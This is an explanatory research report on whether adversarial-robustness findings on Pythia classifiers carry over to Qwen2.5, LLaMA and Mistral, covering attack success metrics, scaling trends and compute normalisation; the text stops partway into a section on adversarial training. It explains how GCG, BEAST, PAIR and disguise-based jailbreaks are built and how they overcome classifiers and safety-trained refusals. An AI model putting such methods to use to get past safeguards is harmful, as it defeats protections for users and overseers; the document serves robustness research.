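# Does adversarial robustness measured on one family of language models, such as Pythia, hold for others?

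## What are adversarial robustness and a model family, and what would it mean for a result to generalise?

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct or intended behaviour on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers first found this kind of failure in image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture could make the model mislabel it, and have since found it in speech recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. An adversarial input to a language model might be a negative film review with ten stray tokens added at the end, which the model then labels as positive, or a request for something dangerous, worded so that a chatbot answers it.

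Researchers did much of the most systematic work on language models with Pythia, a suite of openly documented models that the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the suite. Better-known open models, such as Meta's LLaMA, Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen, were trained on different data and with different methods, so a finding about Pythia may not hold for them.

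### Measuring robustness

*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) uses the attack success rate. Among the examples that a model classifies correctly before any attack, this is the fraction that it classifies wrongly once the attacker has altered them.

Suppose a spam filter classifies 900 of 1,000 emails correctly. An attacker then adds a few tokens to each email, and the filter gets 360 of those 900 wrong. The attack success rate is 360/900, or 40%. It leaves out the 100 emails the filter had already misclassified, because counting them would raise the figure to 46% by including errors the attack didn't cause. The choice between attack success rate and total errors can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose a less accurate filter classifies only 700 of the same emails correctly, and the attacker flips 210 of those. Its attack success rate is 30%,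 so it is more robust by that measure, even though it makes more errors in total (510 against 460).

That last conclusion is somewhat doubtful, because the 700 emails that the weaker filter got right are probably the easy ones. The measure can therefore make a poor classifier look more robust than it is. It works best for comparing models that all do the task well. In Howe and colleagues' first experiments, every model exceeded 83% accuracy on every task, but the larger ones generally scored higher, so a little of this problem remains.

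The measure also assumes that the attack doesn't change the correct answer. If an attacker rewrites a negative review until it is actually favourable, a model that calls it favourable is right. Some of the tasks prevent this by design because a program can check the answer, such as whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer. For the other tasks, the researchers inspected a random sample by hand.

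### Random tokens, GCG and BEAST

Most of the attacks in the Pythia work leave the original text unchanged and append a suffix, which is ten tokens long in these experiments. They differ in how the attacker chooses those tokens.

RandomToken, the crudest method, draws all ten tokens uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary. If the model still answers correctly, the attacker draws another ten, until the model errs or the budget of tries runs out. The method serves as a baseline for what random choice can achieve.

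GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, comes from Zou and colleagues (2023) and requires access to the model's weights. Write $x$ for the text, $s$ for the suffix and $y^*$ for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker tries to bring down the loss

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s),$$

which is small when the model gives the wrong label a high probability. Tokens are discrete, so nobody can slide a suffix gradually downhill. But the gradient of $L$ gives an estimate, for each position in the suffix and each token in the vocabulary, of how far the loss would fall if that token stood there. Howe and colleagues keep the 256 most promising tokens per position, which makes 2,560 possible single swaps, and run 128 of these through the model. They adopt the swap with the lowest actual loss and begin the next round from the new suffix. The trial run is necessary because the gradient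 is only a linear approximation, and replacing a whole token is a large step.

BEAST, from Sadasivan and colleagues (2024), does without gradients. It builds the suffix one token at a time by beam search: a language model proposes likely next tokens, the attacker scores each partial suffix by how well it serves the attack, and only the best few go on to the next step. Since the proposals come from a language model, the result is closer to ordinary text, and filters that screen out improbable strings tend to miss it. The original method takes its proposals from the model under attack. A classifier cannot propose text, so in the enlarged 2025 version of their study Howe and colleagues took them from a small base model of the same family. (A base model is a model after pre-training, the long first stage of training on raw text, and before any training in following instructions or refusing requests.)

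In these experiments, GCG is the strongest of the three attacks. An attack's success rate also depends on how many rounds it is allowed, so the rate is hard to interpret without that number. The researchers allow many more rounds of RandomToken than of GCG because each round takes far less compute.

### A wrong label and a harmful answer

Most of the Pythia results concern classifiers. The researchers take a base model, replace the layer that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities with one that outputs one of two labels, and train the modified model on the task. Only one label is correct for each input, so it is clear whether an attack worked.

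Robustness to jailbreaks is harder to measure. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The model replies in free text, and it may refuse, answer in full, or agree and then supply something useless. A judge (a program, another model or a person) has to decide which of these counts as a failure, and two studies with different judges can report different failure rates for the same responses. The attacker's target is also less direct, because GCG needs a fixed string to optimise for, and attackers commonly choose an agreeable opening to the reply, hoping the model will go on to comply.

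Benchmarks of harmful requests also calculate success differently. They usually report the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer, including requests the model would have answered without an attack. Suppose two chat models each receive 100 harmful requests. The first complies with 2 without an attack and 40 under attack. The second, which has had hardly any safety training, complies with 50 and then 70. The benchmark reports 40% and 70%. The classifier measure would leave out the requests each model answered without an attack. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 38 of the 98 requests the first model had refused (39%) and 20 of the 50 the second had refused (40%). Nearly all of the gap between the benchmark scores therefore comes from requests the second model answers without an attack.

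A trend in classifier errors does not necessarily hold for jailbreaks, within one family or across several. Howe and colleagues chose classifiers because they give a clean measure and because moderation and content filters, which do security work, are classifiers. They also ran a first test of open-ended answers on Qwen2.5 and reported that it behaved much like the classifiers.

### What makes up a family

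A model family is a set of models, usually of several sizes, that are released under one name and share most of their architecture, tokeniser, training data and training method. Any of these could affect robustness, and two families normally differ in several of them.

The architecture is the layout of the network. Pythia, LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are all decoder-only transformers, networks in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, but they differ in some details. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) present their model as Llama with a few changes. One is a sliding window, which limits each token's connections within a layer to the 4,096 tokens before it. Another is grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored values between parts of the attention mechanism. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer in parallel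 instead of one after the other.

The tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Mistral and 151,643 in Qwen2.5. An attack that searches for a ten-token suffix therefore has about 5.7 million times as many candidates in Qwen2.5 as in Mistral, so a "ten-token attack" is a different search in each family. Whether the larger number of candidates helps an attacker would have to be tested.

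The pre-training objective is the task that the model learns on raw text. All four use next-token prediction, so comparing them cannot show the effect of the objective.

Developers disclose least about the training corpus. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists its sources: 67% Common Crawl web pages, 15% from a cleaned web collection called C4, and the rest code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. One of the book collections comes from the Pile, Pythia's corpus, so even these two families are not wholly independent. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) discloses only that the data are a new mix from public sources. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives proportions by kind of content (roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual) but does not name the sources. *Qwen2.5 Technical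 Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes using earlier Qwen models to score the text and write some of it, but does not list the sources either. Jiang and colleagues disclose neither the corpus nor the number of tokens.

Post-training teaches a base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning and then repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, along with separate safety data and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. Harmlessness is one of six criteria used to build Qwen2.5's reward model. Mistral AI calls Mistral 7B Instruct, which it fine-tuned on public instruction data, a "simple and preliminary demonstration". The model's guardrails are in an optional system prompt, a few lines of text placed before the conversation. With this system prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts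 in Mistral AI's own test. A robustness figure for Mistral 7B Instruct is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports whether it used the system prompt.

The table lists what each family's own papers disclose. Among the components listed, RMSNorm keeps the network's internal values in range, SwiGLU is the network's non-linear step, and rotary embeddings encode each token's position in the text.

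| | Pythia | LLaMA (three generations) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sizes | 8, from 70M to 12B parameters | LLaMA: 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B. Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B. Llama 3: 8B, 70B, 405B | 7B only | 7, from 0.5B to 72B |
| Architecture | Decoder; rotary embeddings; attention and feed-forward in parallel | Decoder; RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary embeddings; grouped-query attention in the larger Llama 2 sizes and all of Llama 3 | Llama design plus grouped-query attention and a sliding window | Decoder; RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention |
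| Tokeniser | Byte-pair encoding trained on the Pile; about 50,000 tokens, judging by the parameter counts | Byte-pair encoding, 32,000 tokens; 128,000 in Llama 3 | 32,000 tokens | Byte-level byte-pair encoding, 151,643 regular tokens |
| Objective | Next token | Next token | Next token | Next token |
| Corpus | The Pile: public, English | LLaMA: itemised public sources. Llama 2: public sources, list undisclosed. Llama 3: proportions only, sources undisclosed | Undisclosed | Methods described, list undisclosed; includes synthetic text |
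| Pre-training tokens | About 300 billion | LLaMA: 1.0 or 1.4 trillion. Llama 2: 2 trillion. Llama 3: about 15 trillion | Undisclosed | 18 trillion |
| Post-training | None | LLaMA: released as base models. Llama 2 and 3: separate chat versions with safety training | Instruct version; guardrails by optional system prompt | Instruct versions; over 1 million fine-tuning examples, then two stages of reinforcement learning |

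Models that share a family name can differ substantially. Between the first LLaMA and Llama 3, Meta quadrupled the vocabulary and increased the number of training tokens at least tenfold, so a result "on LLaMA" should specify the generation. Models within a generation can differ too. Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger on 1.4 trillion, so any comparison of sizes there also compares amounts of data. In Llama 2, only the 34B and 70B models use grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5's three smallest models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, while the four larger models use two separate matrices.

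### Why so much of the work uses Pythia

Pythia has fewer of these inconsistencies. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes on the same text in the same order, for 299,892,736,000 tokens each, with the same batch size throughout. They put consistency ahead of performance, for example by using the parallel layer design in all eight models, although the usual advice is against it below 6 billion parameters. They also trained a second model of each size on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. That copy holds about 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it roughly one and a half times.

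Pythia's training corpus is public, and a script reproduces the text each model trained on at each step. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights from different points in training. The next best suite in the Pythia paper's comparison had 30. The 154 consist of the untrained network, ten copies from the first 512 steps, and one copy per thousand steps. Researchers can therefore test when in training a weakness appears, or whether two nearby checkpoints are equally easy to attack. Howe and colleagues used ten Pythia models, from 14 million parameters (smaller than any in the Pythia paper) to 12 billion, a range of nearly three orders of magnitude.

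Even so, the models differ in more than size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion one has 16, and the learning rate falls as the models grow. Because all the models train on the same amount of data, the smallest of the original eight sees about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. Each size also has only one run on each version of the corpus, so an unlucky run can be mistaken for an effect of size.

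Pythia lacks most of the changes made to language models since its release. Qwen2.5's training corpus is sixty times as large and draws heavily on code, mathematics and machine-written text, whereas Pythia's corpus, the Pile, is a curated English collection. Pythia's context window, the longest text it can take in, is 2,048 tokens, while the larger Qwen2.5 models accept 128,000. Pythia's shorter window rules out some attacks altogether, such as filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to continue. Most importantly, Pythia has had no safety training, so researchers can't measure how easily a jailbreak overcomes its refusals until someone fine-tunes it to refuse.

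### Four things that may or may not carry over

"The result generalises" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The least demanding way for a result to generalise is for a trend to have the same direction in another family. Suppose that in family A the attack success rate is 80% at 100 million parameters, 60% at 1 billion and 40% at 10 billion, and that in family B it is 50%, 45% and 40% at the same sizes. Larger models are harder to attack in both families, so the direction generalises. It would not generalise to a family C with rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, because larger models there are easier to attack.

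The slope is how fast the rate changes with model size. A's rate falls 20 points per tenfold increase in size and B's falls 5, so a forecast for B based on A's slope would be badly wrong. A rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly further toward that limit, which is one reason to compare slopes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for a success rate $a$. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about nine times as large as a rise from 50% to 52%.

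The slope also depends on the horizontal axis. Howe and colleagues plot attack success against the attacker's computation as a fraction of the model's pre-training computation. Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same size, but if the Qwen model trained on all 18 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about sixty times as much computation. The same amount of attack computation would then be a fraction about sixty times smaller for Qwen than for Pythia. Two families may therefore match when success is plotted against this fraction but differ when it is plotted against the attacker's absolute computation, or the reverse.

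Somebody choosing a model to deploy wants to know its overall failure rate for a given attack and budget. Families A and B both have a failure rate of 40% at 10 billion parameters, so a study that tested only that size would report that they behave alike. At 100 million parameters, their failure rates differ by 30 percentage points.

The last question is whether the same prompts succeed against both models. Two models that each fail on 50 of the same 100 attacked prompts may share all 50 failures or none; if the failures were independent, they would share about 25. Attackers care most about this question, because a suffix found on an open model is useful against a closed one only if it also works there. Different tokenisers make this transfer harder, because a string that is ten tokens in Pythia may be seven or fourteen in Qwen2.5.

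If the same prompts succeeded at every size in two families, the families would also have the same failure rate at every size, and therefore the same slope and direction. A weaker match doesn't imply a stronger one, so even if the direction matches in Pythia and Qwen2.5, the slope, the failure rates and the prompts that succeed may still differ. Two families are also a small sample from which to predict a third.

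## Are larger models harder to attack, in Pythia and in Qwen2.5?

In Pythia, larger models are harder to attack on average, but on one task a model 1,500 times larger is no more robust. The trend is less clear in Qwen2.5, because larger classifiers are somewhat harder to attack on one task and no harder on another. Most of this evidence comes from one research group. The first version of its study, from July 2024, covered only Pythia. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) added Qwen2.5 in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* and attacked it in the same way on two of the six Pythia tasks. This removes differences in measurement from the comparison, but the models still differ in corpus, vocabulary and much else.

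### The models and the tasks

Howe and colleagues turned ten Pythia models and five Qwen2.5 models into classifiers. Replacing the output layer removes some parameters, including nearly half of those in the smallest Pythia model, which shrinks from 14 million to 7.6 million. The largest Pythia classifier has 11.6 billion. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers left out the two larger sizes because of their cost. None of these classifiers was adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked inputs labeled with the correct answers.

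The researchers trained each classifier for three epochs on 20,000 examples. They repeated the experiments with at least three random seeds and plotted the median. Each Pythia size has only one pre-training run, so changing the seed does not vary the pre-training.

The table lists the six tasks, the number of rounds of GCG (the gradient-based attack) and the accuracy on unattacked inputs. Each accuracy is the minimum the researchers report for the smallest and largest model. A dash means their summary gives no figure.

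| Task | What the classifier decides | GCG rounds | Pythia accuracy, 7.6M and 11.6B | Qwen2.5 accuracy, 0.5B and 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 10 | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 10 | 86.1%, 95.5% | – |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are equal | 10 | 99.5%, 99.5% | – |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 2 | 87.6%, 96.0% | – |
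| Helpful | In which of two conversations the assistant is more helpful | 2 | 60.9%, 60.9% | – |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations the assistant is more harmless | 2 | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% |

The researchers chose the number of rounds for each task so that the success rates would not all be near 0% or 100%. A rate on IMDB after ten rounds therefore can't be compared with a rate on Harmless after two. Comparing the families on one task is safer, since the attack ran for the same number of rounds on both.

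On Helpful and Harmless, the classifiers do only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%. An accuracy of 61% is what a model would get if it reliably classified 22% of the examples and guessed the rest. On that simple picture, 39 of every 61 correct answers are lucky guesses, which a suffix can presumably overturn with little effort. The attack success rate excludes examples the model got wrong before the attack, but it still includes these lucky guesses.

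### Results task by task

In Pythia, larger size helps most clearly on IMDB, where GCG succeeds almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.

On Spam, the trend does not hold in the middle of the size range. GCG succeeds more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 123.7-million-parameter one, which is more than fifty times smaller. Someone who tested only those two sizes would conclude that larger models are easier to attack.

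Size makes no visible difference to robustness on WordLength, although accuracy on unattacked inputs rises with size from about 88% to 96%. The WordLength prompt includes an instruction to ignore everything after the second word, which is where the attacker puts the suffix. The larger Pythia models evidently did not get better at following this instruction.

Howe and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pythia under their other two attacks, RandomToken (random suffixes) and BEAST (suffixes built from a language model's proposals), but the effect of size was weaker than under GCG. The benefit of size measured in Pythia therefore depends partly on which attack is used.

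Howe and colleagues report attacks on Qwen2.5 for only two of the six tasks, Harmless and Spam. Under both GCG and BEAST, size gives Qwen2.5 some protection on Harmless, which matches the average tendency in Pythia, but none on Spam. Pythia doesn't improve steadily with size on Spam either, but its curve is irregular, so the two families are only loosely comparable there. Together, the results support only the weak claim that, without safety training, larger models are not reliably more robust.

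### The steady trend in safety-trained Qwen2.5

In one Qwen2.5 experiment, attacks succeeded less often with each increase in model size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues attacked the safety-trained Instruct versions with GCG on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply answered the request. The researchers counted only the requests that a model had refused before the attack, which keeps the measure close to the one for classifiers.

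They attribute this to the safety training. The curve resembles those of their own classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training, where size also helps more consistently. Before the attack, the smallest model refused 55.6% of the requests and the largest 98.1%, which fits this explanation. Similar post-training seems to have taught the larger models to refuse much more thoroughly, which probably makes the largest model's refusals harder for an attacker to overcome.

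The selection of requests may even understate the trend. The smallest model is scored only on the 56% of requests that it refused, presumably the ones it refuses most readily. It would have done worse on the requests that the largest model refused.

The models tested on StrongREJECT, unlike those in the Spam and Harmless tasks, have had safety training and write free text instead of choosing a label. Either difference could explain a steady trend. Building Spam classifiers from the Instruct models would help separate the two effects, because it would change the training but keep the task.

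### How success grows with the attacker's compute

The results so far compare models of different sizes at a fixed number of rounds. Howe and colleagues also kept the model fixed and gave the attacker more compute, and these results are much smoother. In both families, and at every size, attacks succeed more often with more compute.

They describe the relation with a straight line. Write $\rho$ for the attack success rate and $\kappa$ for the compute the attacker spends. Then

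$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{10^b\kappa^a}{1+10^b\kappa^a}.$$

When success is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and $\rho \approx 10^b\kappa^a$, so the success rate approximately follows a power law with exponent $a$. If $a$ is 0.5, a hundred times as much compute multiplies the success rate by ten, for example from 0.1% to 1%.

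When the attack almost always succeeds, its failure rate follows a power law instead: $1-\rho \approx 10^{-b}\kappa^{-a}$. With the same $a$, using a hundred times as much compute cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. In the middle of the curve, the same increase raises the success rate from 50% to about 91%.

A model can therefore be robust because the attacker starts from a low success rate (a low $b$) or because extra compute raises that rate only slightly (a low $a$). A model with a low $b$ and a high $a$ may look safe in a short test but fail in a longer one.

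### The fitted slopes

Howe and colleagues estimated $a$ for each model, then fitted a second line to these values against the logarithm of model size. Its slope is the change in $a$ for each tenfold increase in parameters. A negative slope means that extra compute helps the attacker less against larger models. The table lists the slopes from the appendix of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, along with $R^2$, the share of the variation in $a$ that the line accounts for.

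| Family and attack | Task | Change in $a$ per tenfold increase in size | $R^2$ | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG | IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 | 10 |
| | Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 | 10 |
| | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 | 10 |
| | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 | 10 |
| | PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 | 10 |
| | WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Harmless | −0.09 | 0.06 | 9 |
| | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 | 10 |
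| Qwen2.5, GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 | 4 |
| | Harmless | +0.11 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.47 | 5 |
| | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 | 5 |

The IMDB slope amounts to a large effect. The largest Pythia model is about 3.2 tenfold steps bigger than the smallest, so $a$ falls by roughly 1.3 between them. If $a$ started at 2, ten times as much compute would multiply the attacker's odds by 100 against the smallest model and by about 5 against the largest.

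Four of the twelve slopes run opposite to the expected direction. Howe and colleagues call the Spam result for Pythia under BEAST unexpected. They also found that $a$ rises with size on WordLength under RandomToken.

The Qwen2.5 slopes are hard to trust as evidence that larger models are either harder or easier to attack. Under GCG, larger models look more robust on Spam and less robust on Harmless, and under BEAST the pattern is reversed. The GCG slopes also conflict with the attack success rates at a fixed number of rounds, where size improved robustness on Harmless and had no effect on Spam. Howe and colleagues warn that the Harmless fit "can be deceiving", because larger models seem more robust on the curves themselves but not on the fitted line.

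Four points are too few for such a fit. If each line has one point per model size, the usual 5% significance test needs an $R^2$ of about 0.40 with ten points, 0.77 with five and 0.90 with four. Only two of the twelve slopes are significant by this test, those for Pythia under GCG on IMDB and Helpful, and the appendix has no Qwen2.5 fits for either task to compare them with. For the two tasks that both families share, the results are compatible with model size having no effect.

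That doesn't show that the families behave alike, because four or five Qwen2.5 models could easily be too few to detect a true slope as large as Pythia's on IMDB.

### What changes when attack compute is a fraction of pre-training compute

The horizontal axis is another obstacle to comparing the families. Running a larger model costs more, so in absolute compute a larger model is always more expensive to attack, even if it gives way after the same number of rounds. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divide the compute of the attack by the compute of pre-training, which they estimate with a standard approximation:

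$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Running the model forward costs about 2 operations per parameter and token, and the backward pass that yields the gradient costs about 4.

Take an email that is 200 tokens long with its suffix. One forward pass costs $2 \times N \times 200 = 400N$ operations. A round of GCG runs 128 candidates, for $51{,}200N$, and computes one gradient, for another $1{,}200N$. Ten rounds come to about $524{,}000N$. (A real attack can be cheaper, because the computation for the unchanged part of the email can be stored and reused.)

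Pythia models were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, so pre-training a model with $N$ parameters took $1.8 \times 10^{12}N$ floating-point operations. The ten rounds took about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ of that. Both amounts of compute are proportional to $N$, so the fraction is the same for every Pythia model, and equal fractions mean equal numbers of rounds. Howe and colleagues used this to correct for a bug that had undercounted the compute for the 11.6-billion-parameter model on Spam. They rescaled its curve until the fractions matched those of the other sizes.

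The token counts for Qwen2.5 are estimates, because Alibaba has given a total of 18 trillion but no figure for each size. The previous generation, Qwen2, used 12 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 7 trillion for the larger ones. Howe and colleagues assume the same proportions for Qwen2.5, which gives 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 10.5 trillion for the rest.

| | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Ten rounds of GCG as a fraction | Relative to Pythia |
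|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 0.3 trillion | $1.8 \times 10^{12}N$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and larger | 10.5 trillion (estimate) | $6.3 \times 10^{13}N$ | $8.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 35 times smaller |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18 trillion (estimate) | $1.08 \times 10^{14}N$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | 60 times smaller |

Suppose GCG needs ten rounds to reach a 50% success rate against both Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two models are equally robust when measured by the number of rounds. But if the attack's compute is plotted as a fraction of each model's pre-training compute, Qwen2.5 would seem 35 times easier to attack, only because Alibaba trained it for longer.

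The longest attacks in these experiments run about 128 rounds, so the two families hardly overlap when attack compute is measured as a fraction of pre-training compute. Against Qwen2.5-7B, 128 rounds use the same fraction as fewer than four rounds against Pythia. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of pre-training compute succeeds about half the time against Pythia. That is about 34 rounds in the example above, while the same fraction would allow 1,200 rounds against Qwen2.5-7B. A comparison at equal fractions would therefore match a short attack on Pythia with a very long one on Qwen2.5.

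The problem affects $b$ but not $a$, because dividing a model's attack compute by a constant shifts its curve sideways without changing its slope. The problem therefore doesn't distort the slopes in the earlier table, whatever their other weaknesses, or the success rates at a fixed number of rounds.

It also affects comparisons within Qwen2.5. If the token estimates are right, the curve for the 0.5-billion-parameter model shifts by a further factor of 1.7 relative to the curves for the larger models. On the normalised plot, the small model will then look easier to attack than it does when attacks are measured by number of rounds, which exaggerates the benefit of size. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for every size, the correct plot would not have this extra shift.

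The best unit depends on the question. The fraction suits a developer who wants to compare the compute used for attacks with the compute used for training. The number of operations suits an attacker, who has no reason to care how long the developer trained the model. The number of rounds is the most informative for comparing families, since it doesn't require a guess about an undisclosed corpus. Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently take more rounds to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes take similar numbers of rounds.

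### Why Qwen2.5 might show a flatter trend

Howe and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the Qwen2.5 models span too narrow a range of sizes. Pythia's largest classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as its smallest, while Qwen2.5-14B has 28 times as many as Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Pythia's results support this. On Spam, the attack success rate rises with model size over a fifty-fold range of sizes, which is wider than the whole range tested in Qwen2.5. If Pythia had existed only in those sizes, its Spam results would have looked at least as discouraging as Qwen2.5's.

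Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes could hide a weak or irregular trend, but probably not one as strong as Pythia's on IMDB. If the attack success rate falls from 98% to 20% over Pythia's 3.2 orders of magnitude in model size, and falls evenly in log-odds, the same trend over Qwen2.5's 1.45 orders of magnitude would take a success rate of 60% down to about 12%. An easy check would be to refit the Pythia results using only the five models above 0.9 billion parameters, which span a similarly narrow range.

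The other explanation is Qwen2.5's training corpus, which is vast and partly machine-written. Howe and colleagues suggest that training on text written by larger models may make small models comparably robust on a simple task such as Spam, but not on a hard one such as Harmless. This would explain the difference between the two tasks, which the narrow range does not obviously explain.

But the synthetic-text explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it has only two tasks to explain. It also implies that a small Qwen2.5 model should be more robust on Spam than a Pythia model of similar size. Even if that is true, Qwen2.5's vocabulary or longer training could be the reason, and nobody outside Alibaba can retrain the model without the synthetic text. The narrow range is the safer explanation for now, because it needs no assumption about a hidden corpus and Pythia's Spam curve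 shows the effect directly.

### Later results on other models

Evidence on size was mixed before Howe and colleagues' study. They recount that Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found a weak link between size and resistance to red-teaming, but tested only three sizes, and that Anil and colleagues (2024) found that filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour works better as an attack on larger models. Later studies have not settled the question, and few are strict replications because most use different attacks and measures.

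The closest study supports the StrongREJECT result. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-Instruct at three sizes with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They repeated each test with ten seeds and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge. Besides GCG, they tried PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and JailBroken, which uses eight ready-made disguises such as role play or an encoded prompt.

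| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: success within 10 steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR: success within 10 steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| JailBroken: success within 10 steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| GCG: compute to reach 50% success (trillion operations) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |

Larger models are clearly harder to attack with GCG, but size hardly helps against attacks that need little compute. An attacker who finds that GCG now takes a lot of compute can switch to ready-made prompts that disguise the request and still succeed 94% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model.

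Most of the increase in the last row comes from model size. The compute needed to reach 50% success rises twenty-fold between the smallest and the largest model, but the largest has 14 times as many parameters, and each step of GCG takes about that much more compute. That leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for any extra steps. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, compute and size both rise by a factor of 2.3, which leaves no increase for extra steps to explain. This division is rough, because the researchers' formula also counts the judge's compute, which doesn't grow with the model under attack. The fall in success within ten steps is better evidence that the larger models resist more, though the success rates include requests that a model might have answered without an attack, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model refuses fewer requests to begin with.

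*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that GCG succeeds less often as models get larger, on both safety prompts and coding prompts. Judging whether replies were harmful by their opening words gave much higher success rates than having GPT-4o judge them.

Larger safety-trained models are more robust only against certain attacks and in certain families. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma-3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. In a typical failure, the larger model opens with an ethical disclaimer and then gives the harmful content in full, while the smallest flatly refuses. This result doesn't contradict the GCG findings, because these prompts rely on wording and have no optimised suffix.

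In several results for classifiers and similar models built on Llama or Gemma, larger models were not harder to attack. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, do a job similar to the Helpful and Harmless tasks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares Skywork reward models built on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which had adversarial training as far as the researchers knew. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted whole sentences succeeded more often on larger models.

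Larger safety filters also scored lower than smaller ones in two model families. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Such scores combine errors caused by an attack with errors the filter would have made anyway, so they are weaker evidence about robustness than an attack success rate.

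*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies word-level changes to multiple-choice exam questions. Small models often matched or outperformed larger ones from the same family, and in several runs the largest Llama-3.2 model lost substantially more accuracy than the smaller ones. But the attack was designed to find changes that hurt some models much more than others, so uneven results are more likely than with an ordinary attack.

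*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which covers 21 models including Pythia and Qwen2.5, argues that larger models are more robust. It tests in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Robustness grows with capacity, most clearly for Qwen2.5-Instruct on a safety task. Below a certain threshold, however, robustness is near zero regardless of capacity. The models below it include the small Pythia models and every model tested from two older families, OPT and BLOOM, so a study of only those two families would have found no effect of size.

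The smallest Qwen2.5 model also achieved a high robustness score on a sentiment task. The researchers discount this score because the model's answers were 18 times less sensitive to the examples on that task than on the safety task, so tampering with the examples could do little to mislead the model.

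## Does adversarial training work alike in Pythia, Qwen2.5, Mistral and LLaMA?

Adversarial training has made models from all four families harder to attack, but the amount of improvement and the side effects vary. Increasing model size alone protected Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers only inconsistently, so Howe and colleagues also trained them on attacked inputs labelled with the correct answers. The two families responded similarly. The evidence for Mistral and LLaMA comes from chat models, among which two models with the same pre-training differed more than some models from different families did.

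### The training loop

Howe and colleagues start with an empty pool for attacked examples and a classifier already trained on 20,000 clean ones. Each round of training then goes as follows.

1. They attack 200 of the original examples, using the model in its current state, and add the results to the pool.
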